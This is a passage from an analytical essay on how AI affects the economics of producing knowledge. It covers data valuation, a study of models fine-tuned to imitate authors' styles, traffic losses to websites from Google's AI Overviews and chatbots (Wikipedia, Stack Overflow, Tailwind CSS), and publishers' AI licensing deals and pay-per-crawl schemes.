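This is a better way to divide a payment, but it isn't necessarily fair to the person who did the work. The magazine copied the figure and still gets as much as the analyst, who spent three months finding it. If nine more websites repeated the figure, her share would fall from 30 points to about 5.5. To pay for discovery, a formula would also need to take into account where the figure came from.

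An exact calculation is impossible for real training data because it would take a separate model for every combination of items, or more than a billion models for just 30 documents. Researchers therefore test a sample of combinations or use influence estimates. An influence estimate starts from a finished model and uses each training item's effect on the weights to calculate whether emphasizing that item slightly more would have improved a particular answer. This avoids retraining, but it approximates the effect of removing one item at a time, so it again tends to undervalue material that has close substitutes.

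These methods also can't determine whether the unit to value is a book, a publisher's catalogue or all the newspapers in a country, because that depends on who can bargain together.

### Copying a single author

A writer's work can matter much more when the aim is to imitate her style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by professionally trained writers and by AI, all imitating well-known authors. Readers did not know which passages were by AI. Some had trained in leading US creative writing programmes, and the others were college-educated members of the general public.

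When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers preferred the AI writing. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that readers favoured the AI and a higher figure means a stronger preference.

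| Readers | Closeness to the author's style | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in creative writing | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General public | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Fine-tuning worked largely because it removed features that mark text as AI-written, such as a high density of clichés. Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

That cost does not include the human effort needed to turn passages into a finished book. A novel also needs a plot and characters that stay coherent over hundreds of pages, which a study of short passages cannot test. And a reader who prefers an imitation when she doesn't know its source may still want to buy the real author's next book. The study therefore shows that the imitation is good enough to compete, but it does not measure how many sales the author would lose.

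These results suggest that a model can learn almost all of a writer's style from their complete works. Style had looked relatively safe because a model can learn little of it from one piece. Writers who have already published a lot are the most exposed, since their books contain everything needed for the fine-tuning. Anyone with the skill can fine-tune an open model this way.

A novelist's books can therefore be nearly worthless for training a general model but indispensable for training one to imitate her. This gives her some bargaining power with a company that wants to sell an official version of her style, but much less against someone who buys one copy of each book and spends $81 to imitate her style, because copyright does not protect style.

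### New facts and prices

Almost all of these experiments treat the world as fixed, so the people in them supply only what is already known. Kang and colleagues scored their models mainly on a collection of text from 2020, so knowing nothing about later events did not lower a model's score. The theory of Marchi and colleagues assumes that human data always come from an unchanging source.

Synthetic data cannot fill that gap. A model could rewrite every existing report on transformers without learning how long the wait is this month. It might estimate the wait well from older figures, but nobody can know whether the estimate is right until someone calls the manufacturers or an instrument records the deliveries. Rewriting and filtering can therefore substitute for another general introduction to transformers much more easily than for the analyst's forty calls.

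Average scores also understate the value of facts that few people need. If one question in a million is about the delivery time for an electrical transformer, a model that always gets it wrong loses only 0.0001% of its score. The utilities that asked could still lose millions of dollars by ordering too late.

The experiments do not include prices either. A gain of 6.73% on Norwegian tests might bring in many new customers or none. The cost of producing the data is no guide to its price. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write the training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. No AI company has had to pay nearly that much, because most of the text already existed and companies could copy it.

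Meta's search for books shows how much the price of training data depends on the alternatives. In 2023, after struggling to reach deals with publishers, Meta compared some of those publishers' catalogues with LibGen, a pirate library. LibGen had most of the books on offer, and Meta stopped trying to license them. The books were still just as useful for training, but Meta could get them for free.

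## Field studies of websites and communities that publish openly

Many websites publish their knowledge for free and rely on visitors for advertising revenue, donations, sales of a paid product, or volunteers to write new articles. When an AI answer replaces a visit, the site may lose income and so produce less new knowledge. But the lost visits may have earned the site almost nothing, and volunteers may keep writing for a smaller audience. Most field studies measure only visits, because researchers can count clicks without access to a publisher's accounts.

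### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI Overviews, short generated answers with links to their sources, above the ordinary results of many searches. People click less often when an overview appears, but this alone does not show that overviews reduce clicks, because Google chooses which searches get one. Someone who searches for the boiling point of ethanol, for example, may not have planned to visit a website anyway.

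In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned who saw the overviews. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and Google as their main search engine. Each installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Asked afterwards, more than 95% of people in the two main groups said they had noticed no change or were not sure.

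*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) found that people clicked 39.8% less often on organic results, meaning unpaid links to other websites, when an overview appeared. That figure comes from the June revision, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes in detail. The figure in the April draft was 38%.

| Searches for which Google offered an overview | April draft | June revision |
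|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Searches without an organic click, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Searches without an organic click, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |

Both versions cover the same 770 people in the two main groups. The revision counts 68,089 searches of all kinds instead of 70,132, and its averages differ slightly.

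The two groups clicked about equally often on searches without an overview, which served as a check because the extension had nothing to remove from them. People who saw overviews did not search more, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. When Google offered an overview, both groups clicked on sponsored results about twice per 100 searches. Google therefore lost no measurable ad clicks while other websites lost visitors, although ad clicks are so rare that the study could have missed a small change.

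The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 41% of the total. Across all searches in the April draft, people averaged 0.52 organic clicks with overviews and 0.64 without, a difference of 19%. According to PPC Land, hiding the overviews added 0.26 clicks to the average search for information but made no clear difference when people wanted to buy something or reach a particular site. Sites that provide information, such as encyclopedias, therefore have more to lose than shops.

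Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding those raised organic clicks by 88%, while hiding overviews lower down made no difference. Google decides where each overview goes, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways. The links inside overviews were little help to publishers. In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that these links produced about 8% of all clicks.

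Users did not seem to miss the overviews. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. In an interview for Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal cautioned that people might forget a small convenience by the time they answered a survey. Saving a few seconds on each of billions of searches could still be worth a great deal to society.

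People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, about 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 for those with the usual page, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. They also rated Google about one point lower. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may not be typical.

The experiment covered two weeks of desktop use and one version of Google's design. It left out phones and did not measure publishers' revenue. The effect seems to last beyond the first two weeks, because the researchers swapped the groups afterwards and got consistent results. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would help publishers, or that Google might move towards AI Mode, which would hurt them. Because the experiment changed the web for only a few hundred people, it also cannot show what publishers do when all their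 readers see overviews, such as closing their sites or charging for access.

### Wikipedia and smaller websites

Google introduced AI Overviews for all US users in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to study traffic to Wikipedia. About 40% of visits to its English edition come from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. They compared monthly search-engine visits to different language versions of the same articles from December 2023 to December 2024, matching about 500,000 English articles with German versions and 531,000 with French ones.

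Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In the German comparison, the average English article went from 4,222 search visits a month before the launch to 3,559 afterwards, keeping 84.3%. The average German version, whose readers had no overviews by default, went from 624 to 557, keeping 89.2%. English traffic ended up 5.45% below where it would have been had it followed the German trend, and the researchers attribute this shortfall to the overviews. The French comparison gives a shortfall of 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

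The method assumes that nothing else made English traffic fall faster than German or French traffic after May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this assumption and found that their result holds if any unrelated drift between English and German traffic after the launch was no more than 40% as large as the biggest monthly change before it, which is a fairly thin margin. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a 16.5% loss, though Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use it only to check the direction of the effect.

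A 5% loss is compatible with Agarwal and Sen's much larger figure, because most searches that led people to English Wikipedia in 2024 involved no overview. If 40% of those searches came from the United States, a third of the US searches produced an overview, and each overview cut clicks by 40%, total visits would fall by 5.3%. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, but the links evidently did not make up for the loss.

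Less popular websites may have lost more. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* summarises a study by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues, who followed 2,041 Americans as they took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their use of search engines stayed the same for about 20 weeks, then began to fall and ended up 21.7% lower. Their visits to the 500 most popular websites did not fall significantly, but their traffic to some 4.5 million mostly small sites, which together account for a quarter of web traffic, fell by 41.8%. People chose when to start using a chatbot, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, the 20-week delay suggests that a two-week study could miss slower changes in habit.

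### Stack Overflow

Visitors write the content on Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming forum. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead leaves no public question for others to answer. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, cited by Koren and colleagues, estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on the site by about 25% within six months, relative to platforms whose users had limited access to the chatbot.

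The fall since then has been far steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The 1,442 questions in July 2026 were 99.3% below the monthly record of 207,204, set in March 2014. The counts leave out questions that users or moderators have since deleted, so the true fall is probably a little larger. They also don't count readers, who can still use an archive of about 24 million questions.

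Factors other than AI also contributed to the decline. Questions were already falling by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022, and many newcomers found the site's moderators hostile. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a 2023 moderators' strike and later changes in the site's AI policy also disrupted the question counts. But if the earlier trend had continued, the site would have received about a million questions in 2025, almost ten times the actual number.

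*The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that communities with stronger social ties held up better after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow lost participation, while developer forums on Reddit showed no similar decline. A chatbot can fix a programmer's bug but is a poorer substitute for the company of other programmers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. Social ties may not explain that gain, because the overviews link to Reddit unusually often.

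### Tailwind CSS

Tailwind CSS is free code that developers use to style web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, earned money by selling ready-made page designs for a one-time payment of a few hundred dollars. Customers discovered these products when they visited the website to read the free documentation. AI coding tools can write Tailwind code without sending developers to the website, so Koren and colleagues treat the company as an early example of the decline in their model.

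In January 2026, Adam Wathan, chief executive of the company behind Tailwind CSS, wrote that documentation traffic had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever (reproduced in Willison, 2026). PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* (2026) reports that the company had just laid off three of its four engineers. Wathan revealed this while turning down a volunteer's proposal to publish the documentation in a form AI models could read more easily. He feared that it would reduce visits to the site even further.

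Lost visits explain only part of the lost revenue. Traffic fell 40% but revenue fell 80%, so revenue per visit dropped by about two-thirds. Wathan gives several reasons in Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, and calls AI a big part of the explanation but not all of it. Revenue peaked in early 2023, when developers were still switching to Tailwind from other tools. Nearly all web developers have since heard of it, and a company that sells one-time purchases needs a steady supply of new customers. Free competition has also grown. AI tools can generate page designs, so they compete with the paid product as well as diverting its customers. Boldrin and Levine's advice to give copies away and sell something alongside them works poorly if AI can supply both.

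News of the layoffs prompted several companies, including the web-hosting company Vercel and Google's AI Studio, to promise sponsorship within days, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* (2026). Wathan later said that sponsors were covering all of the company's expenses. On 9 September, he announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the e-commerce company would give the framework a permanent home. BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* reports that the two sides did not disclose the acquisition price.

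Tailwind Labs' original business failed, and the company has closed its paid products to new customers. The same team still maintains the code those products funded, which remains free and which developers now install more than 110 million times a week. Shopify has a reason to fund that work because its own products rely on Tailwind, much as manufacturers fund research that helps them sell machines. Few projects could expect similar support. In a 2025 survey cited by BetaKit, 51% of respondents used Tailwind, more than any other framework of its kind. A package with 2,000 users might be just as useful to each of them without attracting a buyer.

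### Repetitive questions and low-value visits

Defenders of AI answers argue that the tools mainly eliminate low-value visits and questions that somebody has already answered. The evidence from Stack Overflow's first months after ChatGPT supports them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis by Neha Sharma and Simin Li of 9.3 million questions posted between 2018 and 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month. Novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.

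The later figures are much less reassuring. If 1,672 extra questions were a 3.9% increase, the site had been receiving about 43,000 novel questions a month. In July 2026 it received 1,442 questions in total, so even if all of them were novel, novel questions had fallen by about 97%. Either models learned to handle unfamiliar problems too, or programmers with such problems stopped expecting answers on the site. The loss of routine questions could have caused the second, because experts have less reason to visit a forum where hardly anyone posts.

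Programmers who ask fewer public questions may still be solving as many problems, because they may never post the fixes they work out with AI agents. Researchers therefore can't tell from counts of forum posts whether programmers are producing less knowledge or just publishing less of it. Other programmers and rival AI companies can't learn from fixes that are never posted.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has made a similar argument about visits, saying that people who click after seeing an overview are more engaged. If overviews mostly removed careless clicks, the remaining visits should look better on average. Agarwal and Sen found no such improvement in their revised paper. People who saw overviews were just as likely to return to Google with the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the page. These measures don't capture purchases or subscriptions,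 so an improvement there remains possible.

Visits that add nothing to public knowledge can still pay for work that does. Suppose the transformer analyst runs a free website that earns $20 from advertising per thousand visits. Her basic explanations of how transformers work get 100,000 visits a month and earn $2,000, while her new findings get 2,000 visits and earn $40. If AI answers replace half the visits to the basic pages, readers lose almost nothing, because the answers contain the same explanations. But she loses $1,000 a month that had been paying for her calls to manufacturers.

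### From lost visits to lost income and lost knowledge

The value of a lost visit varies greatly between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the 100 million visits missing from Wikipedia each month would be worth $0.9 million to $3.1 million to a publisher with advertising, or roughly $9 to $31 per thousand visits. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so it loses potential donors and editors instead. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits also turn occasional readers into subscribers and help editors learn what their audience wants, so the advertising figure may be too low for a newspaper.

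Most direct evidence on income comes from the companies themselves. PPC Land reports that Teads, an advertising company, told investors that page views across its publishers had fallen by 10% to 15% in the third quarter of 2025, and that higher advertising prices had not made up for the loss. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and it cut 21% of its staff. That period began two years before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, so other causes may have contributed. Companies that are closing offices or suing Google also have reasons to blame AI for problems it didn't cause.

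There is even less evidence on the production of knowledge. A newsroom that cuts staff will probably publish less, but the cuts do not show whether it dropped original investigations or rewritten press releases. PPC Land also mentions Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site that closed after 21 years. Such a closure ends new work on the site, but others may cover the same subject.

Wikipedia is easier to study because every edit is public. Its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, reported that human page views fell by about 8% in 2025 and blamed both generative AI and social media. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that volunteers contribute more when they have a larger audience. They also describe a 2025 study in which Lyu and colleagues examined popular, recently created articles. After ChatGPT's release, the articles most similar to its output lost more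 readers than the others, but the evidence that volunteers edited them less was weaker. Volunteers may take years to stop contributing, so a study of the first months or years could miss much of the effect.

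## What AI companies pay for licensed content

Publishers that lose visits to AI answers can try to recover some of the income by licensing their work to AI companies. The largest known licences pay a single publisher around $50 million a year. A negotiated fee is direct evidence of what an AI company will pay for human writing, but the writing can be worth far more to the company.

Suppose a newspaper's articles would add $80 million a year to a chatbot company's profits. The company could copy them without permission, which its lawyers expect to cost $30 million a year in legal fees and damages. The company will then pay at most $30 million a year for a licence, however useful the articles are. That limit could fall to almost nothing if courts declared the copying lawful, and would rise to $80 million if they banned it.

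### The deals on record

Publishers at first responded to chatbots by either suing AI companies or licensing content to them. The New York Times sued OpenAI at the end of 2023. A few months later News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI worth $250 million, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In December 2025 Meta signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc., the owner of Allrecipes and Investopedia. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta has since added News Corp and Condé Nast.

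Anthropic held out longest before paying a news publisher. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an Adweek report that the company licensed polling data from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a trade publication as the source of the estimates for two Indian newspaper groups. Reddit, whose users write everything on its forums, announced its Google deal the day it filed to go public, according to *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025).

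| Seller | Buyer | Date | Reported sum | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | 2023 | Undisclosed | Its archive |
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Posts, including for training |
| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | $250 million over five years | News content |
| Associated Press | Google | January 2025 | Undisclosed | A live feed for the Gemini chatbot |
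| People Inc. | Meta | December 2025 | Undisclosed | Unlimited access at a flat rate |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Content for Meta's AI products |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co (*Times of India*) | OpenAI | 2026 | Perhaps $5 million a year | News content |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | 2026 | Perhaps $3 million a year | News content |
| Condé Nast | Meta | 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
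| Associated Press | Anthropic | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Election-night polling data |

News Corp licensed its content to both OpenAI and Meta, for up to about the same amount per year from each, and the AP has licensed its content to three companies. News is nonrival, meaning that one company can use it without leaving less for others. A publisher can also sell to several AI companies without strengthening a rival publisher, unlike the carmaker in Jones and Tonetti's example, which would help rival carmakers by selling its data.

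In 2023, Meta stopped trying to license books after finding most of them in a pirate library, but two years later it was paying for news. It may have paid because it could not get current news quickly enough elsewhere, including from pirate libraries. It may also have come to see unlicensed copying as riskier.

The roughly tenfold gap in fees between News Corp and the *Times of India*'s publisher is weak evidence that News Corp's journalism is more useful. OpenAI may earn less from each user in India, and the two publishers may differ in how much they licensed and how credibly they could threaten to sue. If fees depend partly on the revenue from a country's users, reporting from poorer countries will earn less even when it costs as much to produce or is just as useful to its readers.

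### From archives to current material

Rob Kelly, who once ran content licensing at the magazine publisher CMP Media, keeps a spreadsheet of 99 AI licensing deals. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 covered AI training. By September 2026, he estimated that roughly 40% to 50% of deals focused on training and that retrieval and other uses at answer time were catching up, according to The Media Copilot.

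Those two figures measure slightly different things, because a deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real shift may be smaller. The count also treats a $3 million deal the same as a $250 million one. But the AP's sales follow the same pattern. It licensed its archive in 2023, a live feed in 2025, and data for a single election night in 2026. Ehsan cites media executives who said that in August 2026 Anthropic believed fair use covered what it took from publishers and had no plans to license any of it. Three months later, Anthropic paid for polling data that its users wanted within minutes.

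This shift changes which publishers have something to sell. A newspaper that closed in 2020 and left a million articles would have almost 17 times as many to offer for training as a three-year-old news site that publishes 20,000 a year, but it would have nothing about this week's election. An AI company that lets its licence for the archive lapse keeps whatever its existing models learned from it, unless the contract says otherwise. If the company loses access to the news site, its answers may be out of date the next morning. The news site can therefore ask for money every year, while the archive's owner may have only one good chance to sell.

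Even a fresh fact is worth little to its producer if other sites repeat it, as they did with the BBC's stories. AI companies will therefore pay most for current material that they can't easily get elsewhere within hours, such as the AP's election data. The transformer analyst's figure is hard to get elsewhere only until the trade magazine publishes its summary at noon.

Older material can keep its value in some subjects. People Inc. sells many recipes and explanations of compound interest, which change slowly. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. Kelly doesn't expect training deals to disappear, because people and cameras keep recording more of the world.

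Some sellers want customers more than licence fees. The business directory Yelp has a deal with OpenAI that puts a request-a-quote button in the chatbot's answers, so someone looking for a plumber can become a sales lead for Yelp. Kelly expects The New York Times to settle with OpenAI on similar terms and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside answers. This is Boldrin and Levine's idea of selling something alongside the copies, but it depends on the AI company, which decides whether and where the button appears.

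### Flat fees, crawls and uses

People Inc.'s chief innovation officer calls its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". A flat fee gives the publisher a predictable income. The AI company pays no extra licence fee for each additional answer, so it has no reason to leave useful material out, which is efficient by Arrow's standard. But the publisher earns nothing extra from growth until it renegotiates. Meta's assistant Muse was downloaded more than 10 million times in its first 40 days, and those downloads would not have raised a publisher's flat fee.

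Individual contracts suit large publishers. For everyone else, the internet company Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, tried a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each page they request. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) explains that a site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers have to pay it. When a crawler asks for a page, the two computers exchange the price in HTTP headers, short lines of information that accompany every web request. If the crawler accepts, it gets the page and a confirmation of the charge. The owner manages the payments through the payment company Stripe.

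In July 2026 Cloudflare began to replace this scheme with one it calls Pay Per Use. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that a crawler might fetch a page once and the AI company might then cite it in thousands of answers, or the crawler might fetch it repeatedly and the company never use it. Cloudflare's data suggest that over half of all visits by well-behaved crawlers are to pages that have not changed since the last visit. The company plans to tell crawlers when a page is unchanged, which would save both sides money, but any site that charged by the crawl would lose much of its income.

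Cloudflare's two named partners use different versions of the new approach. Ceramic.ai, an AI search company, plans to pay publishers whenever their content appears in its search results. You.com lets an AI agent buy one piece of premium content when the agent needs it, with no commitment to buy anything else.

Suppose the transformer analyst charges one cent per crawl. If an AI company fetches her report once, stores it and uses it in 5,000 answers, she earns one cent. If she charged a tenth of a cent per use instead, she would earn $5. Charging per use fixes the problem Conroy describes, but $5 is still a tiny fraction of the $60,000 the report cost her.

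A higher rate would not help much. If Anthropic and OpenAI gave the analyst the whole cent they charge for a web search each time her report turned up, she would need six million searches to cover her costs. Perhaps 10,000 people will ever ask about transformer delays, which would earn her $100. A recipe that turned up in 10,000 searches would earn the same, even though her report could save utilities $10 million. A uniform rate per use therefore cannot support work that is very valuable to only a few people, though it can support work that very many people consult.

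You.com's approach could suit her better, because she could set a price based on what the report is worth to a buyer. If 300 utilities and manufacturers each had their agents buy the full tables for $200, she would recover the $60,000. She would be selling reports much as she did before chatbots, except that software would make the purchases. The agents would still have to choose her tables over the magazine's free summary.

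Charging by use also requires defining what counts as a use. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a collective scheme, which Yahoo joined in November 2026, that takes into account how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. A product that consults an article only to check a fact may owe less. Usually only the AI company can count such uses, and it also chooses its sources. If one page costs a cent and another with the same fact is free, the company can save money by setting its software to prefer the free one.

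These charges work only if site owners can block crawlers that don't pay. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare began blocking crawlers used for AI training and AI agents by default on pages with advertising. The default applies to new sites and to free customers who have not changed their settings, and owners can choose to allow the crawlers. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) argues that the policy alone is unlikely to repair the economics of publishing. Google uses the same crawler for its search index and AI training, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from Google's search results. Other AI companies may find ways around the block.

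Conroy calls Pay Per Use an experiment and gives no rates. Ceramic.ai and You.com are much smaller than OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose participation would affect publishers' incomes most.

### Licence income and total revenue

News Corp's two AI licensing deals could together bring in as much as $100 million a year. That would be 1.1% of the company's revenue in the year to June 2026, which was $9.03 billion according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). The table compares this with two other companies, whose figures include some income that does not come from AI.

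| Company and period | Licensing income | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, year to June 2026 | $100 million (both deals at their highest annual rate) | $9.03 billion | 1.1% |
| People Inc., third quarter of 2026 | $52.7 million (includes Apple News and other partners) | $409.9 million | 12.9% |
| Reddit, 2025 | $140.0 million (all income other than advertising) | $2.20 billion | 6.4% |
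| Reddit, third quarter of 2026 | $48 million (all income other than advertising) | $895 million | 5.4% |

News Corp's percentage is low partly because the company also sells books and property listings. Its News Media unit, which includes its Australian newspapers, had revenue of $574 million in the June quarter. Three months of licence fees, $25 million, would be 4.4% of that, though some of the money probably goes to Dow Jones, the separate division that publishes The Wall Street Journal.

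Kelly argues that profit is a better comparison than revenue. The publisher has already paid for the articles, so selling them again costs little, and he calls the income "gravy". In the June quarter, News Corp reported $423 million in segment EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and some other costs. If the $25 million were all profit, it would be about 6% of that. $100 million a year would pay for about 670 journalists at $150,000 each, including expenses, but News Corp could instead spend it on dividends or its property websites.

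At People Inc., licensing has kept the digital business growing. In the third quarter of 2026, visits to its main sites were 26% lower than a year earlier, which the company attributes mainly to AI search, and digital advertising fell by 8%. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that licensing income rose by 49%, which implies an increase of about $17 million. Total digital revenue rose by only $5 million, so it would have fallen by about $12 million without the extra licensing income. Print revenue fell by $25 million, and the company is cutting 195 jobs.

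Licensing revenue can make up for lost digital advertising, at least at a large publisher with well-known brands. Outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue came from AI. The publisher told investors that Meta and Apple News both contributed significantly, but Apple News pays for articles that people read rather than for AI use.

Reddit's annual filing reports non-advertising revenue of $15 million in 2023, $115 million in 2024 and $140 million in 2025 (Reddit, 2026). Most of the increase came in 2024, the year the Google deal began. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026) puts non-advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $48 million, 35% more than a year earlier. Advertising has grown faster, so licensing is becoming a smaller part of the business.

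Much of the licensing income is also up for renewal. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected another $143.7 million from long contracts it had already signed, mostly content licences, with $118.9 million coming in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. eMarketer's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit has discussed ending Google's access to its posts for AI training. Reddit may be threatening to leave to get a higher price, but it may also be better off without the deal.

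The $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit equals about 2.9% of Reddit's 2025 advertising revenue. The licence loses money if Reddit's posts help Google answer questions that would otherwise have sent people to Reddit, and Reddit loses more than 2.9% of its advertising revenue as a result. Using annualized advertising revenue from the third quarter of 2026, the break-even point is 1.8%. Reddit has warned that a continued decline in visits from search could reduce its daily users by more than a tenth in a single quarter. Its advertising revenue would fall by a smaller percentage than its daily users, because people who use its app or log in bring in most of the money.

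The calculation assumes that ending the licence would bring the visits back, but Google could still answer questions from other sources and might send Reddit even fewer visitors. Columbia Journalism Review found in 2025 that traffic to Reddit had surged since it signed its deals with Google and OpenAI. The licence may have increased Reddit's traffic at first and later helped to reduce it. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* reports that Reuters and Politico are also reconsidering what they let Google have.

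### What reaches writers and small publishers

All the sums above are payments to companies. A staff reporter has normally given her employer the rights to her articles in return for a salary, so a licence benefits her only if the employer shares the fee or uses it to keep her employed. Whether a freelancer benefits depends on her contract. The analyst owns her report, so she is better placed than a reporter to keep any fee, but she has no catalogue to attract an offer.

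Reddit collects the money from licensing its users' posts. If it had divided all $140 million of its non-advertising revenue for 2025 equally among 130 million people, about as many as use the site each day, each would have received about a dollar. If it had paid only the most active 1%, they would have received an average of about $108, still far too little to live on. Most users post for reasons other than money, so a shrinking audience may matter more to them than not being paid.

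A fee split among paid journalists would give each person more. If a publisher with 2,000 journalists earned $50 million a year from AI licences and gave them a quarter of it, each would receive $6,250 a year. That would be a welcome bonus, but it would pay for a fairly small part of a year's reporting.

Kelly says medium-sized publishers are losing traffic they used to depend on and have little means of making an AI company pay. Large publishers have lawyers who can negotiate or sue. Small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them, which may be worth more to a new website than any fee it could get. More than 30 owners of US local newspapers, with 400 titles between them, have jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft, but most would find it hard to sue alone.

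The cost of negotiating explains part of this. If a contract takes $20,000 of lawyers' time on each side, a website whose articles are worth $10,000 to an AI company will never get one, even if both sides want a deal. Automatic charges and collective licences could cut that cost. But joining a scheme does not guarantee income. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata, a company set up to share AI revenue with publishers, had not yet paid them.

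### Secret terms and legal peace

Most of what outsiders know about licensing prices comes from leaks, estimates and announcements that suited one of the parties. Condé Nast's deal with Meta became known because the publisher's departing chief executive mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people, and the fee is still secret. According to a headline collected in *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026), the Belgian media group Mediahuis made a €40 million deal with Google without announcing it.

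Publishers have more reason to publicise large fees than small ones, because large fees impress investors and set a benchmark for the next buyer. The known fees therefore probably overstate what a typical publisher gets. News Corp may also receive less than the full amount in "up to $50 million" if the deal has conditions that it fails to meet.

The fee may also buy protection from lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement, so whatever OpenAI pays includes the value of no longer being sued. A publisher that has never sued can offer the same protection. If an AI company pays $50 million a year and would have paid $20 million of that just to avoid litigation, only $30 million is for the content itself. A court ruling in favour of AI companies could cut the next fee by the other $20 million.

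Sellers also face legal costs. The New York Times recently reported $4 million in costs from its AI litigation, which smaller publishers could not easily afford. Kelly thinks The Times sued quickly because it had already agreed to license its work to Google for $100 million, so it knew what the work would sell for. He expects OpenAI to settle before it goes public, when an unresolved lawsuit could put off investors. The Times could then get a better price for the same articles than it would have a year later.

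## Court rulings and collective payment schemes

A producer of knowledge can charge an AI company only if she can refuse to let it use her work. She can do this by keeping the work secret, but once she publishes it, her right to refuse depends on the law, which protects only some kinds of knowledge.

### What the law lets a producer withhold

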